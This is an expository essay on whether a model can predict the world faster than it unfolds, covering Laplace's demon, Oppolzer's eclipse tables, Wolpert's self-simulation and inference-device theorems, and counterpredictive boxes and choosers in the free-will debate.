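# Can a model of the world run faster than the world? Limits on prediction and the trade between completeness and tractability

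## What it means for a model to outrun the world

A forecast is useful only if it arrives before the event. To make one, people usually use a model, a simplified version of what they care about, and run it forward. Weather services do this with equations for the atmosphere, and a driver approaching a junction does it by picturing where the other cars will be in three seconds. In both cases, the model has to reach the future state faster than the world does.

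One argument holds that no exact model can outrun the world. A computer obeys the same physical laws as everything else, and each of its steps takes time. To calculate the future of the whole world, it would also have to calculate its own future, including the end of the calculation it was running, and it is hard to see how it could know that end before getting there. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) argued that a computer can find out how its own evolution ends only by going through it.

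Yet almanacs correctly list eclipses a century ahead. ABC News' *Millions crowd Spanish cities to see country's first total solar eclipse* (2026) describes the crowds that watched the eclipse of 12 August 2026. The Austrian astronomer Theodor von Oppolzer had listed that eclipse almost 141 years earlier. According to Šolc (1999), in *Franz Ignaz Cassian Hallaschka and his book "Elementa Eclipsium"*, his manuscript covered every solar eclipse up to the year 2161 and went to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in Vienna in October 1885. Oppolzer and his assistants, who worked with pencils, were as much a part of the world as any computer is, so either the strict argument is wrong or it doesn't apply to what they did.

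In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse all these data. For this intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Laplace thought astronomy gave a faint idea of it, and pointed to the return of Halley's comet in 1759, which Alexis Clairaut had predicted by working out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path. He also held that a single molecule of air follows a path just as regular as a planet's, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance.

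In Laplace's picture, ignorance is the only obstacle to prediction. He did not give his demon a location, a size or a calculation time, but any real predictor has all three. It is an *embedded predictor*, a part of the world it predicts, so it has to store its data in matter and take time to calculate. Even with perfect knowledge of the present, it could finish a prediction after the event has happened.

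### States, steps and computers

The demon works from a state and a rule. A *state* is a full description of a system at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. For a pendulum, it might be the angle and speed. The *dynamics* is the rule that turns the state at one moment into the state at the next. *Simulation* means computing a later state by applying the dynamics, or an approximation of them, step by step. If s is the current state and f is the dynamics, the next state is f(s), the one after that is f(f(s)), and simulating T steps means applying f T times.

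A computer does this by following an *algorithm*, a finite list of exact instructions that can be carried out without insight. When Alan Turing analysed such procedures in 1936, "computer" was still a job title, and he modelled his machine on a clerk with pencil and paper. *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) describes the limits he set on the clerk, who can take in only so many symbols at once, changes at most one symbol in a simple operation, and has a finite number of states of mind. The mechanical counterpart, a *Turing machine*, moves along a tape of squares, reading and writing symbols one at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Turing also described a *universal* machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine once a description of that machine is on its tape. Apart from their limited memory, ordinary digital computers are universal in this sense.

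The original Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever an idealised clerk can. The *physical Church-Turing thesis* is much broader, holding that a computer can calculate whatever any physical system does. Copeland and Shagrir trace one version to Wolfram and to the physicist David Deutsch, who arrived at it separately in 1985. It states that a universal Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Wolfram made this conditional on matter holding only a finite density of information, and on that information travelling at a finite rate through a space with finitely many dimensions.

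The clause about accuracy is needed because, if positions in space are continuous, as they are in classical physics, an exact position can have endless decimals, which no digital machine can hold. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) distinguishes two notions of simulation. Deutsch meant a perfect match between the simulator's inputs and outputs and those of the system, and he proposed a universal quantum computer to achieve it. The weaker notion requires only an approximation that is close enough for the case at hand. Nobody has proved either form of the physical thesis. Theorists have constructed mathematical examples in which it would fail, but Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that it fails in the actual universe, and they consider it premature to call the thesis true.

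Even if the physical thesis is true, it is of limited use to a forecaster because it sets no time limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) points this out about the original thesis, and the same holds for the physical one. A calculation that took ten thousand years to predict tomorrow's weather exactly would still be consistent with either thesis. A separate *extended* thesis concerns efficiency. It holds that a standard machine can imitate any reasonable computer with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a job of n steps might become one of n² or n³ steps. Quantum computers may be an exception, since a known quantum algorithm factors large numbers far faster than any known method for ordinary machines. Complexity theorists count a polynomial slowdown as efficient, but it could still be too slow for a storm warning, since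 squaring a million steps gives a trillion.

### What "faster" can mean

A model may need fewer computational steps than the system takes. A traffic light with a 90-second cycle goes through a million one-second steps in a million seconds, but a model can calculate its final state without following each step. Dividing 1,000,000 by 90 leaves a remainder of 10, so a light that starts at the beginning of its cycle will end up ten seconds into a cycle.

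A model may also outrun the world by taking less clock time, however many steps it uses. A laptop might perform a million operations to compute one second of a pendulum's swing and still finish in a few thousandths of a second. Whether a model finishes before the event it predicts depends on when it starts as well as how fast it runs. David Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part II* uses this deadline to define prediction. The computer receives its input at time 0, the question concerns the state of some system at time T, and the computer's output must contain the correct answer before T.

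A model can be faster in one of these senses but not in another, and the strict argument is persuasive partly because its meaning of "faster" shifts between them. Wolfram's reasoning is about the number of steps. A *shortcut* is a way to compute a later state in far fewer steps than the system takes to reach it, and he argued that many systems have none, a property he named computational irreducibility. That property alone does not prevent a faster machine from taking the same steps in less time. Wolfram remarks that one computer may do in a single step what another does in two.

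Clock time is the easiest of these to put into a number. The *speed ratio* is

speed ratio = stretch of time simulated ÷ time the simulation takes

and above 1 the model outruns its subject. Imagine a model of a river that needs one hour to simulate three hours of flow, which gives a speed ratio of 3. An engineer who wants the water level twelve hours from now has it after four hours of computing. Suppose, though, that the engineer first needs two hours to collect the gauge readings that describe the river now. The forecast is then ready after six hours, with six to spare. For the level three hours from now, two hours of collecting and one of computing add up to three, and the answer arrives together with the water. Any nearer event is out of reach, even though the model runs at three times the river's pace. In general, with a preparation time d and a speed ratio r, a forecast for time T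 is early enough only if

d + T/r < T

which requires r to be above 1 and T to be longer than d/(1 − 1/r).

Oppolzer did far better than the engineer. His tables cover about 3,370 years, from 1208 BC to AD 2161, and Šolc dates the computing to between 1881 and the end of 1885. He therefore covered roughly 700 years of eclipses for each year of work, by hand. This figure is loose, because most of the span was already history when he began and because he went from eclipse to eclipse without following the Moon hour by hour. But skipping those hours is a large part of how he got ahead.

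### Ways to get ahead, and what they cost

A model can gain on its subject by running on quicker hardware, by using a shortcut, or by leaving detail out.

Faster hardware helps a model outrun its subject when the subject's own steps are slow. A present-day laptop can simulate a 1980s home computer completely, running its programs instruction by instruction at many times the original speed and arriving at exactly the state the old machine would have reached. The advantage disappears when the subject is as fast as the simulator, so a laptop cannot outrun an identical laptop this way, let alone a system that contains the laptop.

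Shortcuts, which reach the outcome without tracing each step, also lose nothing. Wolfram describes much of theoretical physics as the search for them. They work only when the subject has the right kind of regularity, as the traffic light does, and a forecaster cannot create that regularity where it is absent. How often it is absent remains an open question. Wolfram suggested that systems with shortcuts may well be the exception in physics, but he offered this as a thesis. The firmly established cases without shortcuts were special ones, in which a physical or mathematical system can act as a universal computer.

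A model of almost any subject can leave out detail. The driver at the junction tracks a few positions and speeds and ignores the tyres, the engines and the other drivers' thoughts. A complete model would be slow or impossible to run, so the modeller trades completeness for tractability and accepts that the model will be wrong somewhere.

Besides its tables, Oppolzer's book contained 160 maps of eclipse paths. Joe Rao's *The original 'Mr. Eclipse'* explains that Oppolzer computed three or occasionally four points of each path precisely and drew a circular arc through them. On the map for 8 April 2024 the arc ran over New York City, and until about the mid-1960s books and newspapers said the city would see a total eclipse. The shadow passed about 200 miles to the northwest, and New York got a partial eclipse of 91 per cent. The numerical tables in the same book would have given a path within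 about 20 kilometres of modern calculations, but few people worked through them because the maps were much easier to use. Oppolzer had warned in print that the arcs could be well off at places far from the computed points. The maps were good enough to show which part of a continent the shadow would cross, but they couldn't reliably show which cities it would cover.

To judge a simplified model, then, one has to know where it is wrong and whether those errors affect what one wants to predict.

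### Four things one might want to predict

Much of the apparent reach of the strict argument comes from the word "world", which can cover very different targets:

- The whole world, with the predictor in it. This is what Laplace's demon was supposed to know.
- An isolated part of the world, in full detail. Nothing outside the part, the predictor included, disturbs it while the forecast runs.
- A coarse description of a part, such as the temperature and pressure of the gas in a bottle, with no record of the individual molecules.
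- A single question about a part: whether a ball will clear the net, or whether it will rain in Vienna at noon.

The argument about a computer that has to calculate its own calculation applies directly to predicting the whole world. It applies much less to the other targets, because there the predictor can leave itself out. Oppolzer's tables could leave out Oppolzer and his calculations without losing accuracy, because neither had a noticeable effect on the Moon.

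Ordinary forecasting, as Wolpert defines it, is a much more limited task than the demon's. The forecaster measures a system outside the computer to finite precision, and the computer has to answer one specified question about it. The system is closed off from the rest of the universe between time 0 and time T. Even so, Wolpert proved that no physical computer, however fast, can be sure of answering correctly in time for every system external to it. The theorem rules out a machine that never fails on any subject, but it is compatible with a table of eclipses that stays accurate for centuries.

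The eight cases that follow are roughly in the order of these targets. The first is a computer that simulates its own universe, followed by forecasts that their subjects can read. The Solar System is a nearly isolated part. Coarse description becomes the main target for cellular automata (grids of cells that change by a simple rule), gases and the weather. The people, AI agents and protein chemists in the later cases mostly need the answer to one question at a time. The cases differ in how far ahead a model can get and what it has to leave out to get there.

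## A computer that simulates the universe it is in

Suppose someone builds a computer to calculate the exact state of the universe, including the computer itself, at some later moment. If it finished before that moment, it would predict the future as Laplace's demon was supposed to. The builders face a problem before the calculation even starts, because they have to store a description of the whole universe in a small part of it.

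### Storing the world in a part of it

An exact model of everything has to include the computer that holds the model, and therefore the model itself, the model inside that model, and so on. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this problem in *Embedded World-Models*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. They point out that standard theories of rational choice describe an agent larger than its environment, which can hold an exact model of that environment and think through every course of action. An agent that is part of its environment would need a model of itself as big as the whole agent, but "an agent can't fit inside its own head".

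Suppose a world consists of a computer with three bits of memory and a lamp that is either on or off. The memory can hold 2³ = 8 different patterns, but the world has 16 possible states, since each pattern can occur with the lamp on or off. The computer therefore can't give each state its own pattern. More memory doesn't help, because m bits can hold 2^m patterns and the world then has 2^(m+1) states.

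Real computers are more limited, because each working part is made of many parts of the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as an automaton, a simple computing machine, running inside an environment with local rules. Such a machine has a minimum size, and one of its steps may take several steps of the environment, so it generally cannot observe and process its surroundings in full detail or as fast as they change. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* that a computer that is smaller than the universe it simulates and obeys the same laws eventually runs out of resources.

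The count proves that some states of the world have no description that fits in the computer, but the actual state might have one. A very regular world could have a short description, just as the phrase "a million zeros" is much shorter than a million zeros written out.

### Data that arrive too late

Even with enough storage, the computer would need data about the present, and no signal travels faster than light. The *past light cone* of an event is the set of earlier events from which light, or anything slower, could have reached it. A predictor can have data only from its own past light cone, but the event to be predicted happens later and has a larger one. Even in a deterministic world, nobody can predict an event with certainty if it depends on things in its past light cone that are outside the predictor's. Deery and Nahmias call this the light-cone limit in *Why the Manipulation Argument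 Fails*.

Their example is a row of 5,000 dominoes that takes 500 seconds to fall and is meant to switch on a "Happy New Year" sign at midnight. A flare leaves the Sun just as the first domino topples. Its radiation reaches the Earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch, so the sign stays dark. No telescope could have given a warning, because light from the flare arrives no sooner than the radiation. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, cite a larger version from a 1966 story by Larry Niven, in which the core of the galaxy has exploded and the sky over the Earth will look normal until the deadly wave arrives.

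An exact forecast of what will happen here in one day would require the present state of everything within one light-day, which is about 26 billion kilometres, or nearly six times the distance to Neptune. The last of these data would arrive at the same time as the event. The preparation time d in the inequality d + T/r < T would then equal T, so no computer could satisfy the inequality, however high its speed ratio r.

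The limit applies to certainty, which forecasters usually don't need. Deery and Nahmias make an exception for events that are completely shielded from outside influence, and they accept that people can predict some things in the near future with fair confidence, since the Earth is a relatively closed system. Even if the computer were given the full present state of the world, the logical difficulties would remain.

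### A machine that does the opposite of its forecast

In *The Open Universe*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael imagines a database that can answer any question of physical fact. Somebody asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Whether the screen shows "yes" or "no", the answer is false. The question is a legitimate one about a word on a screen. Any other computer could answer it truthfully, and so could this one at any other time.

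The same method gives an informal argument against a computer that simulates the universe faster than the universe runs. Suppose a machine M takes a complete description of a physical state and calculates the state n ticks later in fewer than n ticks.

1. Engineers build a larger machine, M′, around M. It lets M finish, looks up the part of M's result that records what M′ itself will print, changes a 1 there to a 0 or a 0 to a 1, and prints that.
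2. They give M′ a full description of the world at the start, which covers M′, its surroundings and the description itself.
3. M is faster than the world, so it finishes before the moment of printing. Say it finds that M′ will print a 1.
4. M′ prints a 0, and M was wrong.

If M had found a 0, M′ would have printed a 1. So a machine whose predictions are always correct cannot make them ahead of time, at least when its own output is part of the future it predicts.

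The weak point is step 2, because a description that covers the whole world and itself has the same storage problem as before. The engineers might try compressing the input and having M unpack it into a longer description that contains a copy of the compressed input. Unpacking adds no information, so this can work only if the surroundings contain no information beyond what is already in M and the compressed input. Perhaps the contradiction shows only that nobody can supply such an input, in which case it has no bearing on speed.

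The difficulty is much smaller when the forecast covers less than the whole world. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) considers a predictor that must forecast, by a stated deadline, the outcome of a single run of a quantum-control protocol. The controller runs the predictor on a finite description of that same protocol, and the contradiction appears in one readable bit. The contradiction comes from self-reference, not from quantum indeterminacy. Forecasting the whole universe still raises the question of whether a machine can obtain a complete description of itself.

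### How a program can simulate its own universe

A program can do this without containing a copy of itself. The logician Stephen Kleene proved it in 1938, in what is now the second recursion theorem. An English instruction can do something similar:

*Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out all of it, because it consists of a command and a quotation of that command. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) describes a self-printing computer program that works in the same way, with two strings that refer to each other. A programmer who instead added another print command for each missing piece would never finish.

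In its general form, the theorem concerns any computable procedure Q that takes an input x and the text of a program. It guarantees that there is a program e with

e(x) = Q(x, e)

so that e, when it runs on x, does whatever Q would do with x and the text of e. The proof constructs e. For any program t, let S(t) be the program that takes an input x and runs t on the pair (t, x). Let k be a program that turns a pair (t, x) into Q(x, S(t)). Then S(k) is the e we want. On input x it runs k on (k, x), which gives Q(x, S(k)), and that is Q(x, e).

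Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, applies the theorem to whole universes. The simulation hypothesis is the idea that our universe is a program running on somebody's computer, and Wolpert asks whether that computer could be one of our own. The *Journal of Physics: Complexity* published the paper in December 2025 (Santa Fe Institute, *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis*, 2025).

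Wolpert divides a universe into a computer, with state n, and everything else, with state w. Time passes in ticks, and a function g gives the state of both parts at any tick Δt, starting from w₀ and n₀. He assumes that g is computable, that the computer is universal, and that it can extend its memory by any finite amount whenever it needs to. He then proves that for every Δt there is a starting program with which the computer, once it has read in w₀, eventually stops with the complete state of the universe at Δt in its memory, including its own state. He calls this the self-simulation lemma.

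The proof sets Q(w₀, n) equal to g(Δt, w₀, n), the future of a universe whose computer starts with program n. Kleene's theorem then guarantees a program n\* that calculates the future of the universe in which the computer starts with n\*. The nesting of computers inside computers doesn't prevent the calculation from finishing, because it follows the simulated computer only through its first Δt ticks. Those ticks take a finite amount of work to simulate, even if the simulated computer still has more to do.

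Wolpert's illustration is a laptop with expandable memory. Its owner loads the program, enters a description of the rest of the universe, including the owner, and isolates the machine. After some finite time the laptop stops, and its memory holds the state of everything at Δt. The owner needs a source for that description, however. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 1995) distinguishes a "passive" self-description, which a system receives from outside, from an "active" one, which it obtains by inspecting itself. A finite system can contain a passive description and use it to simulate itself, but in general it cannot obtain one by inspecting itself.

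So the regress of models within models does not make such a simulation impossible. Expandable memory avoids the storage argument, since the computer can have more memory when it stops than it had at Δt. Wolpert can assume this because his "universe" may be only a portion of a larger one, with spare matter elsewhere. In a universe of fixed size, Neukart and colleagues' objection would still apply.

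### Why the answer comes too late

Wolpert also proves that a computer that simulates its own universe always finishes after Δt. The bit string ⟨w, n⟩ encodes the two states together. The short proof starts by assuming that the computer finishes at Δt or earlier.

Wolpert's definition of simulation requires the output to stay in the memory once the computer has stopped, so the output is still there at Δt and makes up the memory's entire content, n. The output is also correct and complete, so it encodes the outside world at Δt together with the memory's content at Δt. Therefore

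n = ⟨w, n⟩

with both states taken at Δt. But the right-hand side encodes the content of the memory and something else besides, so it is longer than the content of the memory. No finite string is longer than itself, and the computer cannot have finished in time.

The state of the world with the lamp can be written as one digit for the lamp, 1 for on and 0 for off, followed by the memory's content. If the lamp is on at tick 4 and the memory holds 101, the state is 1101. To have computed this state by tick 4, the computer would already need 1101 in its memory, but then the state would be 11101, which is again one bit longer than the memory's content. Only an endless row of 1s stays the same when another 1 is put in front of it, and an ordinary computer cannot write an endless row in a finite time. By tick 6, however, the memory may have grown by one bit and hold 1101, which is a complete and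 exact record of the state two ticks earlier.

The proof does not depend on the computer's speed. Faster hardware might shorten the delay but could not remove it, so an exact self-simulation always has a speed ratio below 1. Wolpert leaves open how the delay depends on Δt and on the universe's laws, so how far below 1 the ratio falls is unknown. The proof also does not need the contrary machine M′, so even a computer that simply prints what it finds is late.

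Some programs satisfy the lemma, disappointingly, by describing a moment only after it has passed. One of Wolpert's examples reads in the state of the outside world, only counts ticks until Δt, and then works out what the outside world was like at Δt. Its memory at that tick held only the data and the final count, and it still has both, so it can put together a full record. Another example repeats this forever, and each record describes the universe at the tick when the computer completed the previous one. Karl Svozil's *Physical unknowables* makes a similar point with Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives and so falls further behind.

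The Santa Fe Institute explains that simulations within simulations do not have to lose detail from one level to the next. They do fall behind, however, and Wolpert remarks that people watching a simulation of their own universe would notice it running more slowly than the original. A computer can therefore have a complete model of its world if the model does not have to predict events before they happen.

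### What the proof assumes

The self-simulation lemma requires the world to be computable. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) disputes this, arguing that physical reality has content that no algorithm can reproduce. This claim is contested. If it were true, the delay would remain, because the comparison of lengths does not depend on computability, and an exact self-simulation would no longer be guaranteed to finish.

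Without the requirement that the output stay in place, a computer can make a complete forecast of the world it is in. Suppose that at tick 3 the memory holds a single 1, which in the lamp code means "lamp on, memory empty". The computer then erases its memory, and at tick 4 the lamp is on and the memory is empty. The forecast was complete, exact and made one tick ahead. But nobody can keep it, because a lasting copy in a notebook or in someone's head would be part of the world at tick 4, and the forecast would have to describe that copy too.

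The proof also depends on the code. Wolpert describes it as one in which adding a string never makes the result shorter, but his last step needs the code for a pair to be strictly longer than the pair's second member. Without this condition, a shorthand agreed in advance can provide a counterexample. An empty memory could stand for "lamp off, memory empty", a memory that holds 1 could stand for "lamp on, memory holds 1", and every other state could have its own longer code. A computer that works out at tick 2 that the lamp will be on at tick 4 writes a 1 and stops. At tick 4 the lamp is on and the memory holds 1, so the computer has correctly predicted the whole state, including its own memory.

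The builders have arranged the computer's own future beforehand, so its output can describe that future without needing extra space. But this shorthand can cover only some of the possible states, just as 8 patterns cannot give 16 states distinct labels.

### A machine against its own fastest runs

The delay theorem applies to computers that have to describe everything. Calude and colleagues prove that no computer can get ahead of every calculation, including its own, even if it has to give only the result.

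Suppose a universal computer U is a perfect predictor, meaning that for every program that produces a result, U has another program that produces the same result in less time. Of all the programs with which U can produce a given result, one takes the least time. By assumption, another program produces that result even sooner, which is a contradiction. Every universal predictor is therefore "too slow" for certain tasks, including predicting its own most efficient runs.

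The proof is short because the ability it rules out is a very strong one. Most programs waste time, and the proof does not rule out U overtaking those. It also compares only runs on the same machine, so a second computer with a faster clock could overtake even the best runs of U.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller defend a broader claim, that the quickest way to predict a finite machine from within is to let it run. Predicting it in full detail, they argue, would require adding a representation of the machine and the processing power to use it. These additions make the machine bigger, so the representation has to grow too, without end. This is the storage argument again, and it is a good one for a machine with fixed resources. Kleene's construction shows that the regress alone does not rule out early self-prediction when memory can grow, so in that case the argument against it has to rest on Wolpert's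 delay.

### Forecasts that the theorem allows

The strict argument holds for exact and complete prediction from inside the universe, apart from special arrangements such as the shorthand. It no longer applies when the forecaster wants to predict less. Suppose the lamp switches at every tick and someone wants to know only whether it will be on at tick 1,000. Since 1,000 is even, the lamp will be as it was at the start, and the computer can answer at once. The equation reduces to n = w, which a one-bit memory can satisfy. The computer must either leave the lamp undisturbed or allow for any disturbance it causes.

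Even a forecast of oneself can succeed if it is partial. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller describe Pippa, an academic in Michigan who is considering a job in Hong Kong. During a tea break she reflects that she is almost certain to stay, then goes back to deliberating and decides to stay. Her guess leaves out nearly all the detail of her thinking. It also has no influence on the decision, so she doesn't need to account for the guess itself when making the prediction.

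The theorem does not cover approximate forecasts either. Wolpert says he has not studied them, including how long a computer would need to get within a given margin of the truth. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent much smaller than the world might know the correct laws of physics and the starting conditions but still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. In practice it would use high-level models of things like tables and chairs, which leave out most of what would not fit in its memory.

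A computer can also predict something other than itself. Wolpert shows that a universe containing a universal computer can simulate any computable universe, and the two can be separate regions of the same cosmos. This causes no delay, because the computer doesn't have to describe its own memory. By his earlier theorems, it still cannot be certain about every outside system. But it may predict any particular one well ahead of time, provided that the data arrive in time and the computer is fast enough or can find a shortcut.

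## Forecasts that their subject can read and defy

The contrary machine M′ contained its forecaster, so its builders needed a description that covered both the forecaster and the world around it. A much simpler subject, separate from its forecaster, can also defy a forecast. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Somebody enters a forecast of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. An electrician could build it from a few switches, and nothing in it happens by chance.

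The forecaster no longer has to describe itself, so it avoids the storage problem and the delay that affects a computer simulating its own universe. But even if it knows the box's wiring perfectly and has unlimited time, the box flashes red when the forecaster enters "green" and green when it enters "red".

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the problem to an equation. Let P be the forecast and A the action of the box, with 0 for green and 1 for red. A correct forecast requires P = A, but the wiring makes A = not-P. Together these give

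P = not-P

which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Better data and faster hardware make no difference to this equation.

A bystander can easily predict what the box will do. Suppose the forecaster enters 0 whenever its calculation fails to settle on an answer. Anyone who knows this, including the forecaster, can work out that the box will flash red. The forecaster can even record "red" privately and be right, as long as it doesn't enter "red" into the box.

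### Contrary people

Philosophers came to this puzzle through the debate about free will. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that even a machine governed by classical physics could not completely predict itself. Rummens and Cuypers write that two of his three arguments resemble the storage argument. In these, the machine cannot describe its own act of describing, and it cannot hold enough information about itself. The third uses the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper asked whether a machine could predict if it would later be able to answer such a question about the information it would then have. Rummens and Cuypers reply that its designers could make it respond to every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

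Donald MacKay, a British physicist and brain researcher, considered what happens when people hear forecasts of their own choices. Suppose a scientist examines a diner's brain and works out that she will order soup. The calculation describes a brain that has not heard the forecast. If she hears it and believes it, her brain changes, and the calculation may no longer fit. MacKay concluded that her choice remains "logically indeterminate" until she makes it, even in a deterministic universe. Rummens and Cuypers object that he counted a forecast as true only if it would stay true whether or not its subject heard and believed it. By that standard no statement about a future human action is true, even though a scientist who doesn't tell the diner the forecast may well predict her order correctly.

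Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, did without the announcement. His subject is a person for whom surprising the predictor is worth more than any difference between the options, as it can be for a poker player or a general. Such a person could toss a coin, which would cut the predictor's chance of success to one in two, or to one in n if there are n options and a suitable randomiser. Scriven wanted a stronger result, and argued as follows:

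1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the chooser will take a certain option.
2. The chooser has the same information and can work out what it implies before the choice is due.
3. The chooser therefore knows what the predictor expects and takes a different option.
4. So the information either implied something false or implied nothing about the choice.

The predictor can't solve the problem by reversing the forecast at the last moment, because the chooser can work out the reversal too. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help either. "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not," Scriven wrote, and he argued that no sound forecast exists in the first place.

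Critics might say that the argument assumes the chooser is free, and that no one could defy a forecast based on complete knowledge. Scriven answered with an experiment on himself. A predictor guesses at random whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is only 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one that did.

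### Who has time to finish

In 1966 Lewis and Richardson pointed out in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that Scriven had tacitly assumed that both the predictor and the chooser could finish their calculations. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough computing power to finish the forecast, and the chooser can defy the forecast only after finishing a copy of the same calculation. How much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does.

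Suppose a predictor and a chooser are each trying to work out what the other will do, and each needs at least one more step of calculation than the other has. If the predictor has 100 steps and the chooser has 80, the predictor finishes and the chooser never learns the forecast. If the chooser has 120 instead, it escapes prediction, but only because the predictor runs out of steps and has to guess. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other.

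Lewis and Richardson did not prove that real predictors and choosers are like this. They found no reason to believe the premise, and they took its strange conclusion as a good reason to reject it. They accepted that for any given predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it, but denied that Scriven had found one who defeats every predictor. Giving the chooser unlimited time does not save Scriven's argument, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and both might then calculate for ever.

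So speed can decide the outcome when the subject has to reconstruct a hidden forecast. The statistician I. J. Good also connected the puzzle with speed, in his 1971 paper *Free Will and Speed of Computation*. Rummens and Cuypers think that Good, like Lewis and Richardson, had in mind a contest in which the predictor revises the forecast, the subject reverses its plan, and the faster of the two wins. A predictor could win such a contest by waiting until the subject had no time left to react, but Rummens and Cuypers doubt that this would count as predicting. In their own version, the forecast is due at a fixed time and reaches the subject well before the action, so a faster predictor gains nothing. This version matters most in practice, because people who receive a warning early enough to act on it also have time to defy it.

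Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible, according to notes by Rudy Rucker that Calude and colleagues quote. A mischievous person who learned the theory could act to negate it, so Gödel concluded that the theory exists but "no mischievous person will learn it". Similarly, he thought that time travel was possible but that nobody would ever succeed in killing their past self. He added that people who knew themselves completely would not deliberately do the opposite of what they wanted.

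The last remark is plausible for someone who only wants to do what the forecast describes. It doesn't cover someone who most wants to prove the forecast wrong, and Gödel gave no reason why such a person should fail to learn the theory. Calude and colleagues suggest that the calculation would take too long, since no universal computer can outpace its own fastest runs. That might keep people from working out their own forecasts in time, but somebody else could still tell them, just as somebody else enters the forecast into Ismael's box.

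### Two computers that predict each other

A theorem from 2000 does not assume that the subject can read the forecast or wants to defy it. Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I* starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe, each complete from beginning to end. A question sorts these histories into groups, one for each answer, so "Will the lamp be on at noon?" makes two groups. Because a computer is part of the universe, its input and its output also sort the histories. For example, it prints a 1 in some histories and a 0 in others.

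In this framework, a computer can reliably answer a question if some input guarantees the right answer, meaning the computer is right in every history in which it has that input. Wolpert places no restriction on how the computer gets the answer, and the input may even contain it.

Suppose two machines, A and B, must each print a 0 or a 1 before noon. A's task is to print what B will print, and B's task is to print the opposite of what A will print. A is right if the two outputs are the same and B is right if they differ, so exactly one of them will be wrong.

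The general proof can use a grid with a row for each input of A and a column for each input of B. Wolpert assumes that the machines are independent, in the sense that any input of one can occur together with any input of the other. Every cell then stands for at least one possible history. In this small example the cells record whether the outputs are the same:

| | B has input 1 | B has input 2 |
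|---|---|---|
| A has input 1 | same | same |
| A has input 2 | different | different |

Here A can predict B. Input 1 guarantees a correct answer to "What will B print?", and input 2 does the same for "What is the opposite of what B will print?" To predict A equally well, B would need one column containing only "same" and another containing only "different". Neither can exist, because A's two rows put both words in every column. This holds for a grid of any size, so two independent machines can never both predict each other reliably.

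The theorem also implies that no computer can reliably predict every system outside it if the universe has room for an independent copy of that computer. Otherwise the original and the copy would each reliably predict the other, which the theorem rules out. Wolpert notes that the universe surely has room for a copy of anything people could build.

Speed is irrelevant because the proof compares only what the machines print, and even an infinitely fast A has to print a 0 or a 1. Whichever machine sees the other's output before printing can make the other wrong, A by copying B's output and B by printing the opposite of A's. One of them always fails, even if they have no contact after they receive their inputs, or if they print their answers after the event in question. The theorem therefore rules out infallibility for slow computers as well as fast ones, although Wolpert presents it as a proof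 that no computer can be sure of "processing information faster than the universe does".

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, gave the theorem a simpler form. An *inference device* has a set-up, which somebody can choose, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The definition covers measuring instruments and memories as well as computers that make predictions. Wolpert proved that every inference device fails on at least one yes-or-no question, and he showed how to construct such a question about the future.

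Suppose we collect all the states the universe could be in today with "yes" on the device's screen, and use the laws of physics to work out which states they lead to tomorrow. We then ask the device whether tomorrow's state will lie outside that second collection. If it displays "yes", tomorrow's state will be inside, and if it displays "no", tomorrow's state will be outside, so either answer is wrong. The correct answer depends only on what the screen shows today, even though the question mentions tomorrow's universe. In this it resembles the question that Ismael's database could not answer correctly, which was whether its display would read "no".

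The theorem guarantees that a device will fail on at least one question, but the device could still answer many others correctly. Which question it fails on depends on the device, and Wolpert proved that for any single question, some device answers it correctly. Lewis and Richardson had drawn the same distinction when they accepted that each predictor could have its own chooser, but not that there could be one chooser for all predictors. However, Wolpert's devices are pairs of mathematical functions, and proving that one exists doesn't mean that anyone could build it.

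### Determinism and the right to remain silent

Scriven concluded that determinism does not imply predictability. Even if the laws of nature fix everything that happens, a perfectly informed forecaster can fail. A choice to defy a forecast has causes, and an observer might explain it exactly afterwards, even though nobody could have predicted it.

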